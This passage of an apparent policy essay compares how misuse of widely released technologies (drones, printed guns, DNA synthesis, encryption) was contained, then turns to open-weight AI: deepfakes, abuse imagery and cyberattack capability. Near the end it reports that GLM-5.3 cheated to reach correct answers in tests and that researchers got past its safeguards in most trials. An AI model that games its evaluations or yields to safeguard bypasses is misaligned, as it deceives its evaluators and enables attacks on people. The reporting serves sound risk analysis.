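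The rise came just after January 2024, when the government banned drones within 400 meters of closed prisons. The ban makes it easier to prosecute a pilot the police catch, but it doesn't stop a drone in the air. Window grilles and netting can block deliveries without special legal powers. In early 2025 the chief inspector of prisons, Charlie Taylor, complained that two high-security prisons, Manchester and Long Lartin, had let these basic protections fall into disrepair.

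Investigators have had more success against the people behind the flights. In March 2024 the US state of Georgia announced about 150 arrests, including those of eight prison employees, and the seizure of 87 drones in one smuggling case. As with the encrypted phone networks, police got results by finding an organization, without help from other drone owners. Neither the British nor the Georgian figures show that deliveries fell for long.

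### Airports and the drones nobody found

Gatwick, Britain's second-busiest airport, repeatedly closed its runway between December 19 and 21, 2018, after reports of drones. Airlines canceled or diverted about 1,000 flights, affecting some 140,000 passengers. Police logged 129 sightings and judged 109 credible, many from airport staff. Yet they never found a drone or a culprit, and no confirmed photograph exists. Police arrested a local couple who were not involved and later paid them £200,000. The airport had no equipment to check whether the sky was clear of drones, so it had to rely on witnesses, and each new report restarted the wait to reopen the runway.

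Drone incidents similarly disrupted airports across Europe in the autumn of 2025. On September 22, Copenhagen airport closed for nearly four hours and Oslo for about three, according to International Airport Review. Munich shut twice in less than 24 hours in early October, and the second closure affected at least 6,500 passengers, Newsday (2025) reported. In Belgium, a series of incidents between November 2 and 9 halted operations at Brussels Airport, according to Euronews (2025).

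Many politicians suspected Russia. The Dutch newspaper Trouw reviewed about 60 reported incidents in 11 countries from August to November and found only four with confirmed Russian drones, according to The Moscow Times' *Majority of Reported Drone Incidents in Europe Not Linked to Russia* (2025). All four were in Poland, Romania or Moldova, so they don't explain the closures in Denmark, Norway, Germany or Belgium. Some of the other reports may have involved real drones that belonged to someone else. But some of the 500 tips Danish authorities received in a single day were about stars, and Fortune (2025) reported that officials couldn't confirm hundreds of possible sightings.

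Longer records suggest a moderate increase. Germany's air traffic control service counted 192 drone disturbances at airports in 2025, up 36 percent from 141 the year before, according to Euronews. Travelers and staff had been told to watch for drones that year. A mistaken report can still disrupt flights, because an airport can't safely ignore a report it can't check.

### Who may stop a drone

The Star's *Explainer-Drone incursions* (2025) reports that most airports that have bought counter-drone equipment can detect drones but can't stop them. The law is a large part of the reason. American law treats a drone as an aircraft, so shooting one down can be a federal crime under the statute that protects airliners from sabotage. Communications law bans private jammers, and taking over a drone's control link may break laws against hacking and wiretapping. The owner of a stadium or a power station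 can detect a drone and call the police, but until recently most police couldn't legally stop it either, because only four federal departments, including Defense and Homeland Security, had an exemption.

These limits exist for good reasons. Jamming can disrupt phones and navigation nearby, and a disabled drone can hit people or property when it falls. In the models of distributed defense, extra effort by one defender never makes anyone else less safe, but a jammer can endanger neighbors. Defenders also misidentify targets. The White House concluded that many of the drones people reported over New Jersey and nearby states in late 2024 were probably piloted airplanes, according to DroneDJ (2025). Wiebe de Jager, a Dutch drone expert, told The Star that anyone who intervenes has to "be absolutely sure, that something is hostile".

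Drones therefore partly support the claim that restriction disarms defenders, although the rules in question restrict jammers and guns while leaving drones on sale. Governments have responded by giving more officials the power to act:

- In the United States, the defense bill of December 2025 let state and local police and prison agencies stop dangerous drones, after federal training and with approved equipment. Ahead of the 2026 World Cup, the federal government gave host states and the Washington area $250 million for counter-drone work.
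- Germany's government proposed in October 2025 to let police shoot drones down.
- Lithuania gave its military wider powers to fire on drones near restricted zones.
- Denmark temporarily banned civilian drone flights, which made any drone in the air suspicious but grounded the people who obeyed.

None of these changes lets an ordinary business defend itself. A warehouse or a private hospital still depends on police who may be half an hour away, but most drones leave within minutes.

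### The Islamic State over Mosul

Armed groups were early to use the same consumer drones in combat, where nobody enforced any rules. During the battle for Mosul, from October 2016 to July 2017, the Islamic State flew hobby drones to watch Iraqi troops and drop small explosives on them. General Raymond Thomas, who led US special operations forces, later said that 70 drones were in the air on one day and that the Iraqi advance nearly stopped. The coalition controlled the skies with fighter jets, but soldiers on the ground could only shoot at the drones with rifles.

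The Islamic State bought its drones and parts through ordinary commercial channels. Researchers at West Point's Combating Terrorism Center traced purchases to at least 16 companies in seven countries. DJI added parts of Iraq and Syria to its no-fly map in 2017, but nobody has shown that this made much difference. American forces brought in jammers, and Iraqi units began to fly armed drones of their own. The attacks dwindled as the group lost the city and its workshops, so it is impossible to say how much the jammers helped.

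### How Ukraine built an air defense from many parts

Ukraine has come closer than any other country to a distributed defense against drones, in which many independent people help. Since 2022 Russia has attacked Ukrainian cities with the Shahed, an Iranian-designed drone that flies hundreds of kilometers and explodes on impact. Each one costs as little as $35,000, according to figures from the think tank CSIS cited in C4ISRNET (2026). A Patriot interceptor missile costs more than $3 million, about 85 times as much.

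Civilians first helped by providing information. In October 2022 volunteer programmers released ePPO, an app that lets people point a phone toward a drone or missile and report it with one tap. Hundreds of thousands downloaded it. Two engineers also started a network of microphones on poles that could track a Shahed drone by the sound of its engine. By 2024 Ukraine had nearly 10,000 of these microphones, according to General James Hecker, who then commanded US air forces in Europe. He said each cost $400 to $500, so the network cost less than two Patriot missiles.

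The reports and sensors guided mobile fire groups, whose crews, some of them part-time volunteers, fired machine guns from pickup trucks. Hecker said they brought down 80 of 84 drones on one night, though that was presumably a good night. Cheap detection mattered because a machine gun has a short range and the crew has to know where to wait.

Volunteers also paid for early interceptors, small fast drones that chase and destroy other drones. According to Gwara Media (2026), Ukraine began to use them at scale in 2024, after large charities raised money to buy them. They started bringing down Shaheds in 2025. By the end of the following winter, they accounted for about 30 percent of the Russian drones that Ukraine destroyed, according to an air force commander cited in Romanenko (2026), *Interceptor drones down one in three Russian drones*. Ukrinform's *Interceptor drones shot down over 70%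 of Shahed drones over Kyiv* gives a higher figure, but only for Shaheds over Kyiv and its outskirts in February.

Interceptors have given Ukraine the cheap defense against slow drones that was missing when Shevlane and Dafoe wrote in 2020. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy said they cost $3,000 to $5,000 each and succeed over 60 percent of the time on average, C4ISRNET reported. At 60 percent, destroying one drone takes $5,000 to $8,300 worth of interceptors, well below the price of a Shahed, although this leaves out crews and radar. The defense works only for a country willing to build the whole network.

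Defense also makes attacks more expensive. CSIS's *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia’s Drone Strikes* estimates that Russia spends about $350,000 on Shaheds, the price of roughly ten drones, for every target it hits. Even so, a hit with Russia's most cost-effective missile costs about three times as much.

### What the volunteers needed from the state

None of these contributions would have worked alone. The app sends reports to the military, and users log in through the government's digital identity service, which makes it harder for Russia to flood the system with false alarms. The sensors are useful because commanders combine their readings with radar data to send crews to the right place. Meduza's *Putin claims that Ukraine has no ‘antidote’ to Russia’s new jet-powered drones* (2026) describes the interceptors as part of a single network with acoustic, radar, optical and infrared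 sensors.

Money mattered as much as coordination. Ukraine turned to interceptors because Russian attacks were using up Western missiles faster than allies could replace them (Livingstone, *These are Ukraine’s $1,000 interceptor drones the Pentagon wants to buy*, 2026). Brave1, a state-backed agency founded in 2023, funds and tests new weapons from hundreds of startups and speeds up their approval. More than 20 companies made 100,000 interceptors in a year, according to the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Results of Ukraine’s Defense Industry in 2025* (2026). That many interceptors would cost $100 million at $1,000 each, or $300 million to $500 million at the $3,000 to $5,000 Zelenskyy gave. Charities could show that the idea worked, but they could hardly have supplied enough interceptors for a national air defense.

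### Jet-powered drones and the latest figures

In the spring of 2026 Ukraine's air defenses seemed to be winning. Kossov (2026), in *As Russia breaks air attack record, Ukraine's interception rate climbs to 90%*, reported that the rate had recovered after a poor 2025. The Defense Ministry credited new systems and better versions of old ones. Then Russia switched to jet-powered drones, which fly at 300 to 350 kilometers an hour, about twice as fast as propeller-driven ones. It launched around 350 in June and 1,500 in July, according to Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi (2026) in *A war of drones*. They blame Ukraine's leaders for failing to foresee the change. In late September Ukraine was stopping only 55 percent of the jet drones, and Zelenskyy said Russia planned to spend $12 billion on these and similar weapons in 2027 (Zoria, *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%*, 2026).

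Ukraine's drone defences have since partly recovered. The October figures come from the Armed Forces of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defence neutralised over 4,800 russian Shahed drones in October* (2026). The most recent figures come from the General Staff, as reported in Vivdych's *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week* (2026).

| Period | Propeller-driven drones stopped | Jet-powered drones stopped | Source |
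|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 80.2% (all types) | – | Kossov |
| March 2026 | 90% (all types) | – | Kossov |
| Late September 2026 | – | 55% | Zoria |
| October 2026 | 89% | 66% | Armed Forces of Ukraine |
| One week in late November 2026 | 91% | 77% | Vivdych |

All of these rates come from the Ukrainian side. Meduza points out that Ukrainian officials have an obvious stake in what they report. Photographs of wreckage confirm which drones Russia uses, but not the rates.

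The rates also don't show how many drones get through. In October Russia launched 6,473 Shaheds of both kinds and Ukraine destroyed 4,859, which left 1,614, or about 360 a week. In the November week, when both rates were higher, the number that got through was only modestly lower, at about 325, of which 255 were jets. Not every drone that gets through hits something, and the two counts may not cover exactly the same types.

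*Ukraine's top war charity names only way to save $25,000* (Mukhina, 2026) cites an estimate that stopping a jet drone can cost from $2,000 to $4 million, depending on the weapon. The estimate comes from a foundation run by the volunteer fundraiser Serhii Sternenko, which says only cheap interceptors can keep the defense affordable. The foundation has an interest in saying so because it raises money for such interceptors, but the difference in cost supports its claim. Russia is paying more too. Meduza reports that jet drones cost several times as much to produce as the older ones.

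Ukraine largely caught up with the slow Shahed drone once it could cover most approaches, as Garfinkel and Dafoe's model predicted. Faster drones then reopened gaps in its coverage.

### Factories with their own air defense

Since November 2025, Ukraine has also let private companies shoot down drones, which almost no business elsewhere may do. Under a government decree, firms can form air-defense groups to protect workers, factories and power facilities. They pay most of the costs, but they can get weapons from military units and must act under military command, according to Ukrinform's *Приватна ППО знищила вже майже 90 повітряних цілей* (2026). Nearly 100 companies had joined by mid-October 2026.

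The groups began fighting in the spring and had destroyed almost 90 targets by mid-November. The country's forces as a whole destroyed more than 8,000 in October alone, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine (*Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 8,000 air targets in October*, 2026). The groups' total is about 1 percent of that, though it may matter a great deal to the factories concerned. In November, the legal newspaper *Закон і Бізнес* reported, the government lowered the minimum age for crews from 21 to 18 and let participating firms protect other companies under contract. Companies that can't afford their own crew can now hire another firm's. The military still decides when crews may fire.

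## What separates the contained cases from the failures?

Ukrainian companies pay for their own air defense because drones hit their factories. In most of the other cases, the people who could have stopped the misuse weren't the people it hurt. The table compares the cases on this point and six others, and splits cases whose parts had different outcomes. The entries for marginal harm are rough judgments, because nobody has measured it directly.

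| Case | Misuse and its trend | Marginal harm | Chokepoint? | Fix that copies cheaply? | Did defenders bear the losses? | Time defenders had | Who did most of the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software that updates itself | Contained for most users; repairs stay ahead of attacks | High until the fix arrives | Yes, the software maker | Yes | Mostly | Weeks | Outside researchers and software makers |
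| Neglected devices | Not contained; largest traffic floods about 30 times those of 2016 | High for unskilled attackers | Partial: domain operators and big networks | Often, but it didn't reach them | Rarely; strangers suffered | Weeks (Conficker) to two months (WannaCry) | Internet firms, volunteers and police |
| Strong encryption | Tolerated; police meet it in at least 30% of US wiretaps, up from 0.3% in 2015 | Low for gangs, higher for careless offenders | Only for special criminal phones | No | No | Decades | Police |
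| Kit guns | Partly contained; California's guns without serial numbers down a third since 2021 | Moderate: buyers avoided background checks | Yes, kit sellers | No | No | About five years before the main rules | Lawmakers, regulators and courts |
| Printed guns | Small but rising; 32 to 325 recoveries in 20 US cities | Low where guns are plentiful, high where they are scarce | Weak so far | No | No | 13 years since the first design | Police |
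| Made-to-order DNA | No known attack | Possibly enormous | Yes, suppliers, with gaps | Partly: free screening software | Partly: suppliers fear lawsuits | More than 20 years | Suppliers |
| Drones in peacetime | Rising at prisons; airport trend unclear | High for smugglers | Partial: makers' software limits, now weaker | Only against careless pilots | Yes, but most couldn't legally act | More than a decade | Police and prison staff |
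| Drones over Ukraine | Partly contained; about 325 got through in one November week | High: cheap long-range attacks | No | No; each drone needs another interceptor | Yes | About three years for slow drones, months for jets | Armed forces, with volunteers and firms |

### Fixes, chokepoints and police

Self-updating software is the clearest success, because its fixes cost almost nothing to copy and its makers can deliver them to everybody. A fix does little for people it never reaches. Conficker, for example, spread through machines that had never received an existing patch. Kit guns can't be patched, yet police recovered fewer of them after governments pressured the few companies that sold the kits. Pressure at a chokepoint can therefore reduce misuse even without a technical fix.

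A chokepoint also works only if its owner keeps using it. DJI chose to stop enforcing its no-fly zones in Europe and the United States, and many DNA suppliers screen orders only because they choose to.

The table broadly fits a forecast about AI attacks that Brundage, Avin and colleagues made in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018). They expected defenses to prevail where solutions are visible, need little new coordination and suit people's existing incentives. Automatic updates meet all three conditions. Neglected devices fail the last one, and they pointed out that a botnet's victims usually can't repair the devices in it. They also expected small businesses, poorer states and individuals to depend on protection built into widely used products, which is how most people get patches and encryption.

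Ukraine fits the forecast less well, because its defense needed an enormous amount of new coordination. It shows that a country can defend itself without a cheap fix or a chokepoint if it is desperate enough and can afford to. Prisons and airports also bore their own losses, but most of them had no legal power to bring a drone down. Peacetime defenders had far more time than Ukraine, but that didn't make up for the lack of legal power, and they made less progress.

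Police action explains less than its prominence in the table suggests, because police were active in the failures as well as the successes. They did best against organizations with a server, a seller or a leader, such as EncroChat and the Georgia prison smugglers, and much of their success came from finding such a chokepoint. Their raids on booters had only brief effects, because customers could move to new sellers.

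### When few people try

Some misuse may have stayed rare because it was difficult or because few people wanted to do it. If so, it should stay rare even where the defense is weak. The MIT test exposed weak screening by DNA suppliers, yet no known attack has followed, so difficulty or low demand probably explains more than screening does. Recoveries of kit guns, by contrast, fell after the rules tightened, so the rules were probably holding back people who wanted the guns.

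Low demand also matters in cybercrime. *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* tries to explain why most people avoid regular harm even though they ignore most security advice. Even if there were two million attackers, two billion internet users would outnumber them by 1,000 to one. An attacker who wants money also has to earn more from the average attempt than it costs, including the cost of finding people worth robbing. If one account in 10,000 is worth attacking and the attacker needs one success in every 20 attempts, the attacker has to find a visible trait that is about 500 times as common among the valuable accounts as among the rest. Without such a trait, the search costs more than the thefts bring in, and most people who are vulnerable escape.

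*Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) concludes that people who attack in bulk face a total-effort defense instead of a weakest-link one. An attacker who knows the name of a user's dog may occasionally get into that user's bank account, but finding out the names of a million users' dogs would cost far more than the information is worth. Careless users benefit from the care that others take, because it makes this type of attack less profitable. The weakest-link model therefore overstates the danger of mass crime for profit.

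The argument covers only attackers who need to make money. A government spying on one politician or an extremist printing a gun can accept a loss. Profits can also change while defenses stay the same. *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* described ransomware as just one possible way to earn money from infected computers, and suggested it would work best against people without good backups. Ransomware gangs have since extorted huge sums, so criminals evidently got much better at turning access into money. Where low profits had been keeping misuse down, it could rise without any mistake by the defenders.

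### Which communities could police themselves?

Clubs and online groups sometimes restrain their own members without help from the state. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom won a Nobel Prize for studying how farmers, fishers and herders do this with shared water, fish and pasture. In *Polycentric Governance of Complex Economic Systems*, Ostrom lists eight principles that long-lived groups tended to follow. Three of them are especially relevant to misuse:

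- Boundaries: everyone knows who may use the resource and who may not.
- Monitoring: members, or people who answer to them, watch what users do.
- Graduated sanctions: penalties start very low and grow if somebody keeps breaking the rules.

The evidence for the principles is fairly strong. Ostrom cites a review of more than 100 studies, two-thirds of which confirmed that lasting systems followed most of the principles and failed ones didn't. The published version, *A Review of Design Principles for Community-Based Natural Resource Management* (2010), covers 91 studies and also finds good support for the principles. In laboratory games about a shared resource, groups that could talk and adopted their own system of fines earned 90 percent of the best possible return. In a field experiment, villagers who discussed how much to take from a forest showed more restraint than villagers under an outside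 rule with a one-in-sixteen chance of inspection.

Zhou and Ianchenko (2026) argue in *Addressing Negative Commons Governance with Positive Commons Principles* that Ostrom's principles work for reducing misuse as well as for preserving shared resources such as fisheries. One of their two cases is the Linux kernel, the core of the open-source operating system, whose developers try to keep out faulty and malicious code. Anyone can propose a change, but trusted maintainers decide which changes to pass on to Linus Torvalds, the project's founder. Discussions are public, and penalties range from a rejected change to a ban. In 2021 the project banned everyone using a University of Minnesota email address because researchers there had deliberately submitted flawed code. Its leaders also decided to undo the university's earlier contributions.

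Linux therefore meets all three conditions, at least for people who write its code. Its maintainers have no such control over people who use the code, so a criminal can run Linux without their permission. XZ also had a boundary for contributors, but the attacker got past it by doing helpful work on the project.

Other communities met the conditions only for people who wanted to belong. Model aircraft clubs and the iGEM biology competition could exclude people who broke the rules, but nobody enforced the amateur biologists' codes of ethics, and anyone expelled from a printed-gun group keeps the files. In all of these cases, a determined misuser lost very little by leaving the group, so good norms can explain why members behaved well but not why outsiders did.

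The volunteers who fought computer attacks restricted who could join them. Schmidt (2014), in *Secrecy Versus Openness*, studied the response to the Conficker worm and the defense of Estonia in 2007, when floods of traffic and other attacks overwhelmed parts of the country's internet for three weeks. Technical experts from Estonia and abroad handled the Estonian crisis, with the country's computer emergency team as their hub. In both cases the defenders, much like open-source programmers, shared information, acted on their own initiative and were often more loyal to the community than to their employers. But Schmidt found that newcomers usually needed existing members to vouch for them, mainly because the defenders feared that the attackers would join.

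The Rendon Group drew a similar lesson from Conficker. Its recommendations, which core members of the Conficker Working Group helped write, call for membership based on trust, agreed rules on sharing data, and a way to check that people follow them. The volunteers with the best record of containing attacks kept their discussions closed to strangers, which complicates the case for wide release, because that case usually rests on the idea that openness and distributed defense go together.

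Wide release also removes the boundary around users, since anyone may have the tool. Stern (2011), in *Design principles for global commons*, similarly concludes that drawing a boundary around users makes little sense for resources such as the climate. Stern still thinks Ostrom's approach, with some changes, can help with the risks of emerging technologies. He keeps monitoring and graduated sanctions, and adds principles such as investing in science and planning for institutions to adapt. Monitoring and sanctions are harder when users live under different governments, which is one reason states and large firms did so much of the work listed in the table.

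### Dynamite and the AK-47

Two older weapons can be used to check these patterns. The security scholar Audrey Kurth Cronin examines both in *Power to the People*. The book distinguishes open innovation, where the public can buy and adapt a technology, from closed innovation, where governments or experts control it. Alfred Nobel patented dynamite in 1867 for peaceful uses such as construction. It was an open technology, and Americans could buy it in Oregon for 36 cents a pound (Cronin 2020, *Technology and Strategic Surprise*). Cronin blames dynamite for the first global wave of modern terrorism, in which attackers killed or injured thousands of civilians.

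*Terror and Technology From Dynamite to Drones* (Hammes, 2020), a review of Cronin's book, reports that the vast majority of 1,291 recorded bombings took place within 150 miles of an explosives factory. This is consistent with easy access increasing attacks, but it is weaker evidence than it seems, because a circle with that radius covers more land than England and Wales combined, and factories, cities and labor disputes tended to be in the same regions.

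According to Hammes, regulation reduced dynamite bombings in Europe in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. The United States did not regulate dynamite, and its bombings continued until the country dealt with the grievances behind them. Stiles (2023), in *Book Review − Power to the People*, puts more weight on cooperation between European police forces and intelligence services, which Cronin considered essential. Europe used both, so comparing it with the United States can't show which one worked. Dynamite looks like the kit guns in that governments could regulate its sellers, it had no technical fix, and nothing suggests that its honest owners protected anyone from bombers.

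The AK-47 was a closed technology that spread anyway. The Soviet army adopted the rifle in 1949, and factories in the Warsaw Pact countries, Egypt and China later supplied legal and illegal markets around the world. Stiles gives an estimate of about 250,000 deaths a year from the AK-47 and its offshoots. Many of the killers would have used another rifle, so much of that is not marginal harm. But the case shows the risk of relying on chokepoints, because governments controlled the original design and could control the factories, yet the rifles still reached insurgents and criminals. The rifles also last for decades, so closing a factory leaves millions in circulation. Controls on dynamite sales can take effect sooner, because each stick explodes only once and bombers need new supplies.

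Cronin's *Terrorist Innovation in the Digital Age* also gives some support to low demand as an explanation. Cronin accepts that most terrorists still use familiar weapons, including vehicles and knives, but argues that open digital technology is gradually changing what they choose.

### How much can so few cases prove?

With a handful of cases and several possible explanations, some explanation will probably fit by luck. Suppose somebody labels five unrelated cases as successes or failures, then tosses a coin to decide whether each of six features is present in each case. A given feature has a 6 in 32 chance of matching at least four of the five results. The chance that at least one of the six features does so is:

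1 − (26/32)⁶ ≈ 71%

Splitting the five cases into eight rows adds less evidence than it appears to. Kit guns and printed guns share many of the same laws, police forces and buyers, so they aren't independent. People also tend to split a case after seeing that its parts ended differently, which makes the explanation look better than it is.

Ostrom's team spent years coding successes and failures, and recorded 27 kinds of rule about who could use a resource and 112 about what users could do. Ostrom had hoped to find specific rules that led to success but had to give up. Only broader principles held across many places. This suggests it is safer to conclude that chokepoints help than that specific measures, such as serial numbers or waiting periods, would work for the next tool.

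The choice of cases can also make the defenders look more effective than they are. Schmidt looked for incidents that were significant, limited in time and well documented, which is sensible for a close study. But emergencies of that kind bring experts together, while slow failures, such as the millions of computers that nobody cleaned after Conficker, get less attention.

The way misuse was measured also changed, and several early counts, such as the FBI's count of locked phones, were much too high. Police records undercount misuse when officers fail to recognize a printed gun or never catch an abuser. A modest rise or fall in any of these figures could come from better counting alone.

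The best comparisons, such as the randomized warnings about Heartbleed, test particular defenses. Nobody has a similar comparison for wide release itself, because we can't observe what would have happened if Zimmermann had kept PGP private. The evidence is therefore much stronger on whether a defense helped than on whether releasing the tool was a good idea.

Some failures may not have happened yet. The dynamite bomb that killed at least 30 people on Wall Street in 1920 exploded 53 years after Nobel's patent, while the FGC-9 printed gun is only six years old. Verdicts can also change quickly, as they did in Ukraine when Russia switched to jet drones. Ukraine could learn from the drones that got through and improve its defenses. Stern warns that this kind of learning isn't possible where the damage can't be undone, and an epidemic started with made-to-order DNA might be such a case.

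## What has happened since capable AI models became downloadable?

Downloadable AI has an even shorter record than the FGC-9 printed gun. Stability AI released the weights of Stable Diffusion, which generates images from text, in August 2022. Open-weight models that can carry out much of a cyberattack by themselves arrived only in 2026. The evidence now covers several years for images and a few months for hacking, and for biology it consists mostly of laboratory tests.

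### Deepfakes and child-abuse images

Users of Stable Diffusion soon began sharing add-on files that make an image model depict a particular person. In 2025 researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute counted nearly 35,000 publicly available deepfake files of this kind, which had been downloaded almost 15 million times since late 2022. Of these files, 96 percent were for depicting identifiable women, and many were plainly meant for sexual images. These figures don't measure the number of victims, because some downloaders made nothing harmful and others could make thousands of pictures with one file.

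The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds child-abuse material and gets it removed, found 20,254 AI-made images on a single dark-web forum in one month of 2023. Its analysts examined about 11,000 of them and judged nearly 3,000 to be criminal under British law. Offenders favored open models because they could run them privately. The charity confirmed 13 AI-made abuse videos in 2024 and 3,440 in 2025. Any improvement in analysts' ability to spot such videos could hardly explain the whole increase.

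American figures are harder to use because Amazon's false alarms distorted the 2025 total of reports to NCMEC involving generative AI. Those reports had risen from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024.

Faked nudes existed before AI, so some of this harm would have happened without it. But editing a photograph convincingly took skill, and the new tools need almost none. In a survey of 1,200 young Americans by the child-safety group Thorn, one in 17 said somebody had made a deepfake nude of them. Most teenagers who make these images probably use "nudify" websites, which make the images for them, and never download a model. The publication Indicator studied 85 such sites in 2025 and estimated that they had 18.5 million visitors a month.

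Model-sharing sites acted late. Civitai, which hosted most of the deepfake models in the Oxford count, removed models of real people in May 2025 under pressure from payment companies. By July, users had copied more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, according to the news site 404 Media. Payment companies had also hurt the booter trade by cutting off sellers, but the deepfake models were free and easy to move to another host.

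Developers couldn't undo their releases. Stability AI filtered sexual images out of the training data for the second version of Stable Diffusion, but many users kept using the first. In August 2024, the company Runway removed version 1.5 from Hugging Face, nearly two years after publishing it, but other people had copies.

Lawmakers and police have concentrated on people who publish or sell the images:

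- The US Take It Down Act of May 2025 made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones. Since May 2026 platforms have had to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request.
- San Francisco sued the operators of 16 nudify sites in August 2024, and at least 10 of the sites went offline or blocked Californian visitors within a year.
- In February 2025 Europol announced 25 arrests in a case against a Danish seller of AI-made abuse images and his customers.
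- Britain's government proposed that month to punish possession of AI tools designed to make child-abuse images, much as British prosecutors already punish possession of gun files.

These measures can shrink a business or get a picture removed, but they barely affect someone who makes images at home and shows them to nobody. In 2025 a federal judge in Wisconsin ruled that the Constitution protected a defendant's private possession of obscene AI-made images, although other charges against him stood. Prosecutors appealed the ruling.

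Closed models can cause the same harm when their owners permit it. In January 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok, the model built into the social network X, had produced about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days. X then restricted the feature under pressure from regulators. Nobody could have imposed such a restriction on downloaded copies of Stable Diffusion. That model's many honest users did not protect victims, and the available counts show no sign that anyone has contained the misuse.

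### How far behind are open models at hacking?

Governments have begun to measure the adaptation buffer for cyberattacks. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which compared two Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with closed models. The models attempted 70 short security tasks and simulated network attacks, including one with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The open models performed like closed ones released 4 to 7 months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months.

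GLM-5.2 trailed by four months on the short tasks and by nearly seven on the long attack. AISI has less confidence in the second figure because the institute has only a few simulated networks, none with active defenders. A run of the long attack cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for comparable closed models. Because cheaper models allow more attempts for the same money, attackers may not need the best one.

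The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached a similar conclusion in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). CAISI called GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at its release in June, with hacking abilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests, but it never refused on 10 tasks that involved building a working exploit with no stated criminal purpose. CAISI added that anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines can get around its safeguards.

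Two security companies found GLM-5.2 on par with leading American models at investigating attacks and discovering flaws, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). But finding a flaw is only part of an attack, and CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was much weaker at turning flaws into working exploits.

Its successor largely removed that weakness. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026, but held back the weights for two weeks to strengthen the model's safeguards, because it had become so good at finding and exploiting flaws. Selected security partners could use it in the meantime. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that Z.ai deliberately trained the model to find vulnerabilities, and that the company said its models had already found more than 2,400, over 1,000 of them serious. Z.ai also offered to scan open-source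 projects for bugs. It planned to reserve the most sensitive functions for verified users, according to Baptista and Chen.

According to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai published the weights on August 28 and conceded that it could not control what people did with them. A two-week delay is shorter than the roughly one month that Kenna's customers needed to fix half of their vulnerable machines.

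ExploitBench, a test designed at Carnegie Mellon University, shows how fast the open models improved. It gives a model 41 known flaws in the engine that runs web programs in Chrome and scores how far the model gets toward full control of the software.

| Model | Open weights? | ExploitBench score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Yes | 21.4% | CAISI |
| Kimi K3 | Yes | 32% | CAISI |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | No | 38.1% | CAISI |
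| GPT-5.5 | No | 40.7% | CAISI |
| GLM-5.3 | Yes | 54.4% | KIberblick, from Z.ai |
| Claude Mythos Preview | No | 57.2% | CAISI |
| Claude Mythos 5 | No | 78.0% | Baptista and Chen, from Z.ai |

Z.ai's figures may be slightly high, since it reported 24.4 percent for GLM-5.2 and CAISI measured 21.4. Even so, GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced on April 7 and kept from the public because of its hacking ability. Defenders had less than five months before anyone could download a model with roughly the same score, although the best closed model had moved well ahead by then. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimates that GLM-5.3 was 6 to 7 months behind on a broader index of hacking tests. These estimates use different tests, so they don't show that the gap is still shrinking.

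Outside testers confirmed that GLM-5.3 was an advance. Japan's AI Safety Institute found it more than twice as capable as GLM-5.2 at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that the testing firm Irregular saw it complete some multi-stage attacks, though in separate tests it broke its instructions and cheated to get correct answers.

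Z.ai's two weeks of extra work on safeguards for GLM-5.3 seem to have achieved little. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past the safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but they acknowledge that GLM-5.3 can help defenders.

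### More attacks on old weaknesses

In early November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that AI could bring an unprecedented rise in cyber incidents within months. Defenders were already finding and fixing far more flaws. According to Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, the Linux kernel project alone had patched over a thousand flaws in a month, but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation.

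Three weeks later the agency reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. This is compatible with the earlier statement, because the recent attacks used familiar weaknesses. The NCSC said the tools gave attackers no ability that a typical attacker had lacked, but made attacks faster, cheaper, larger and more persistent. In the earlier formula for total harm, AI had so far mainly increased the number of attempts. Most of the harm should therefore fall on organizations that neglect basic security, as it did with Conficker and WannaCry.

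The NCSC linked the lower costs to combining hacking frameworks, which let AI agents run the steps of an attack, with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". According to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the framework getting the most attention was Artex, which attackers reportedly used against the European Commission. People originally built such frameworks to test their own defenses, and criminals are now misusing them as they did Cobalt Strike.

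The rise began within weeks of GLM-5.3's release, but without counts of attacks by model, nobody can say how much of it came from wide release. The illegal resellers can give criminals access to closed models too, and some attackers were using open-source agents before GLM-5.3's weights came out. Axios reported in August that researchers had found such agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government.

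The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) predicts that AI will make attackers faster and more efficient but is unlikely to change their basic goals.

### Criminals use closed models as well

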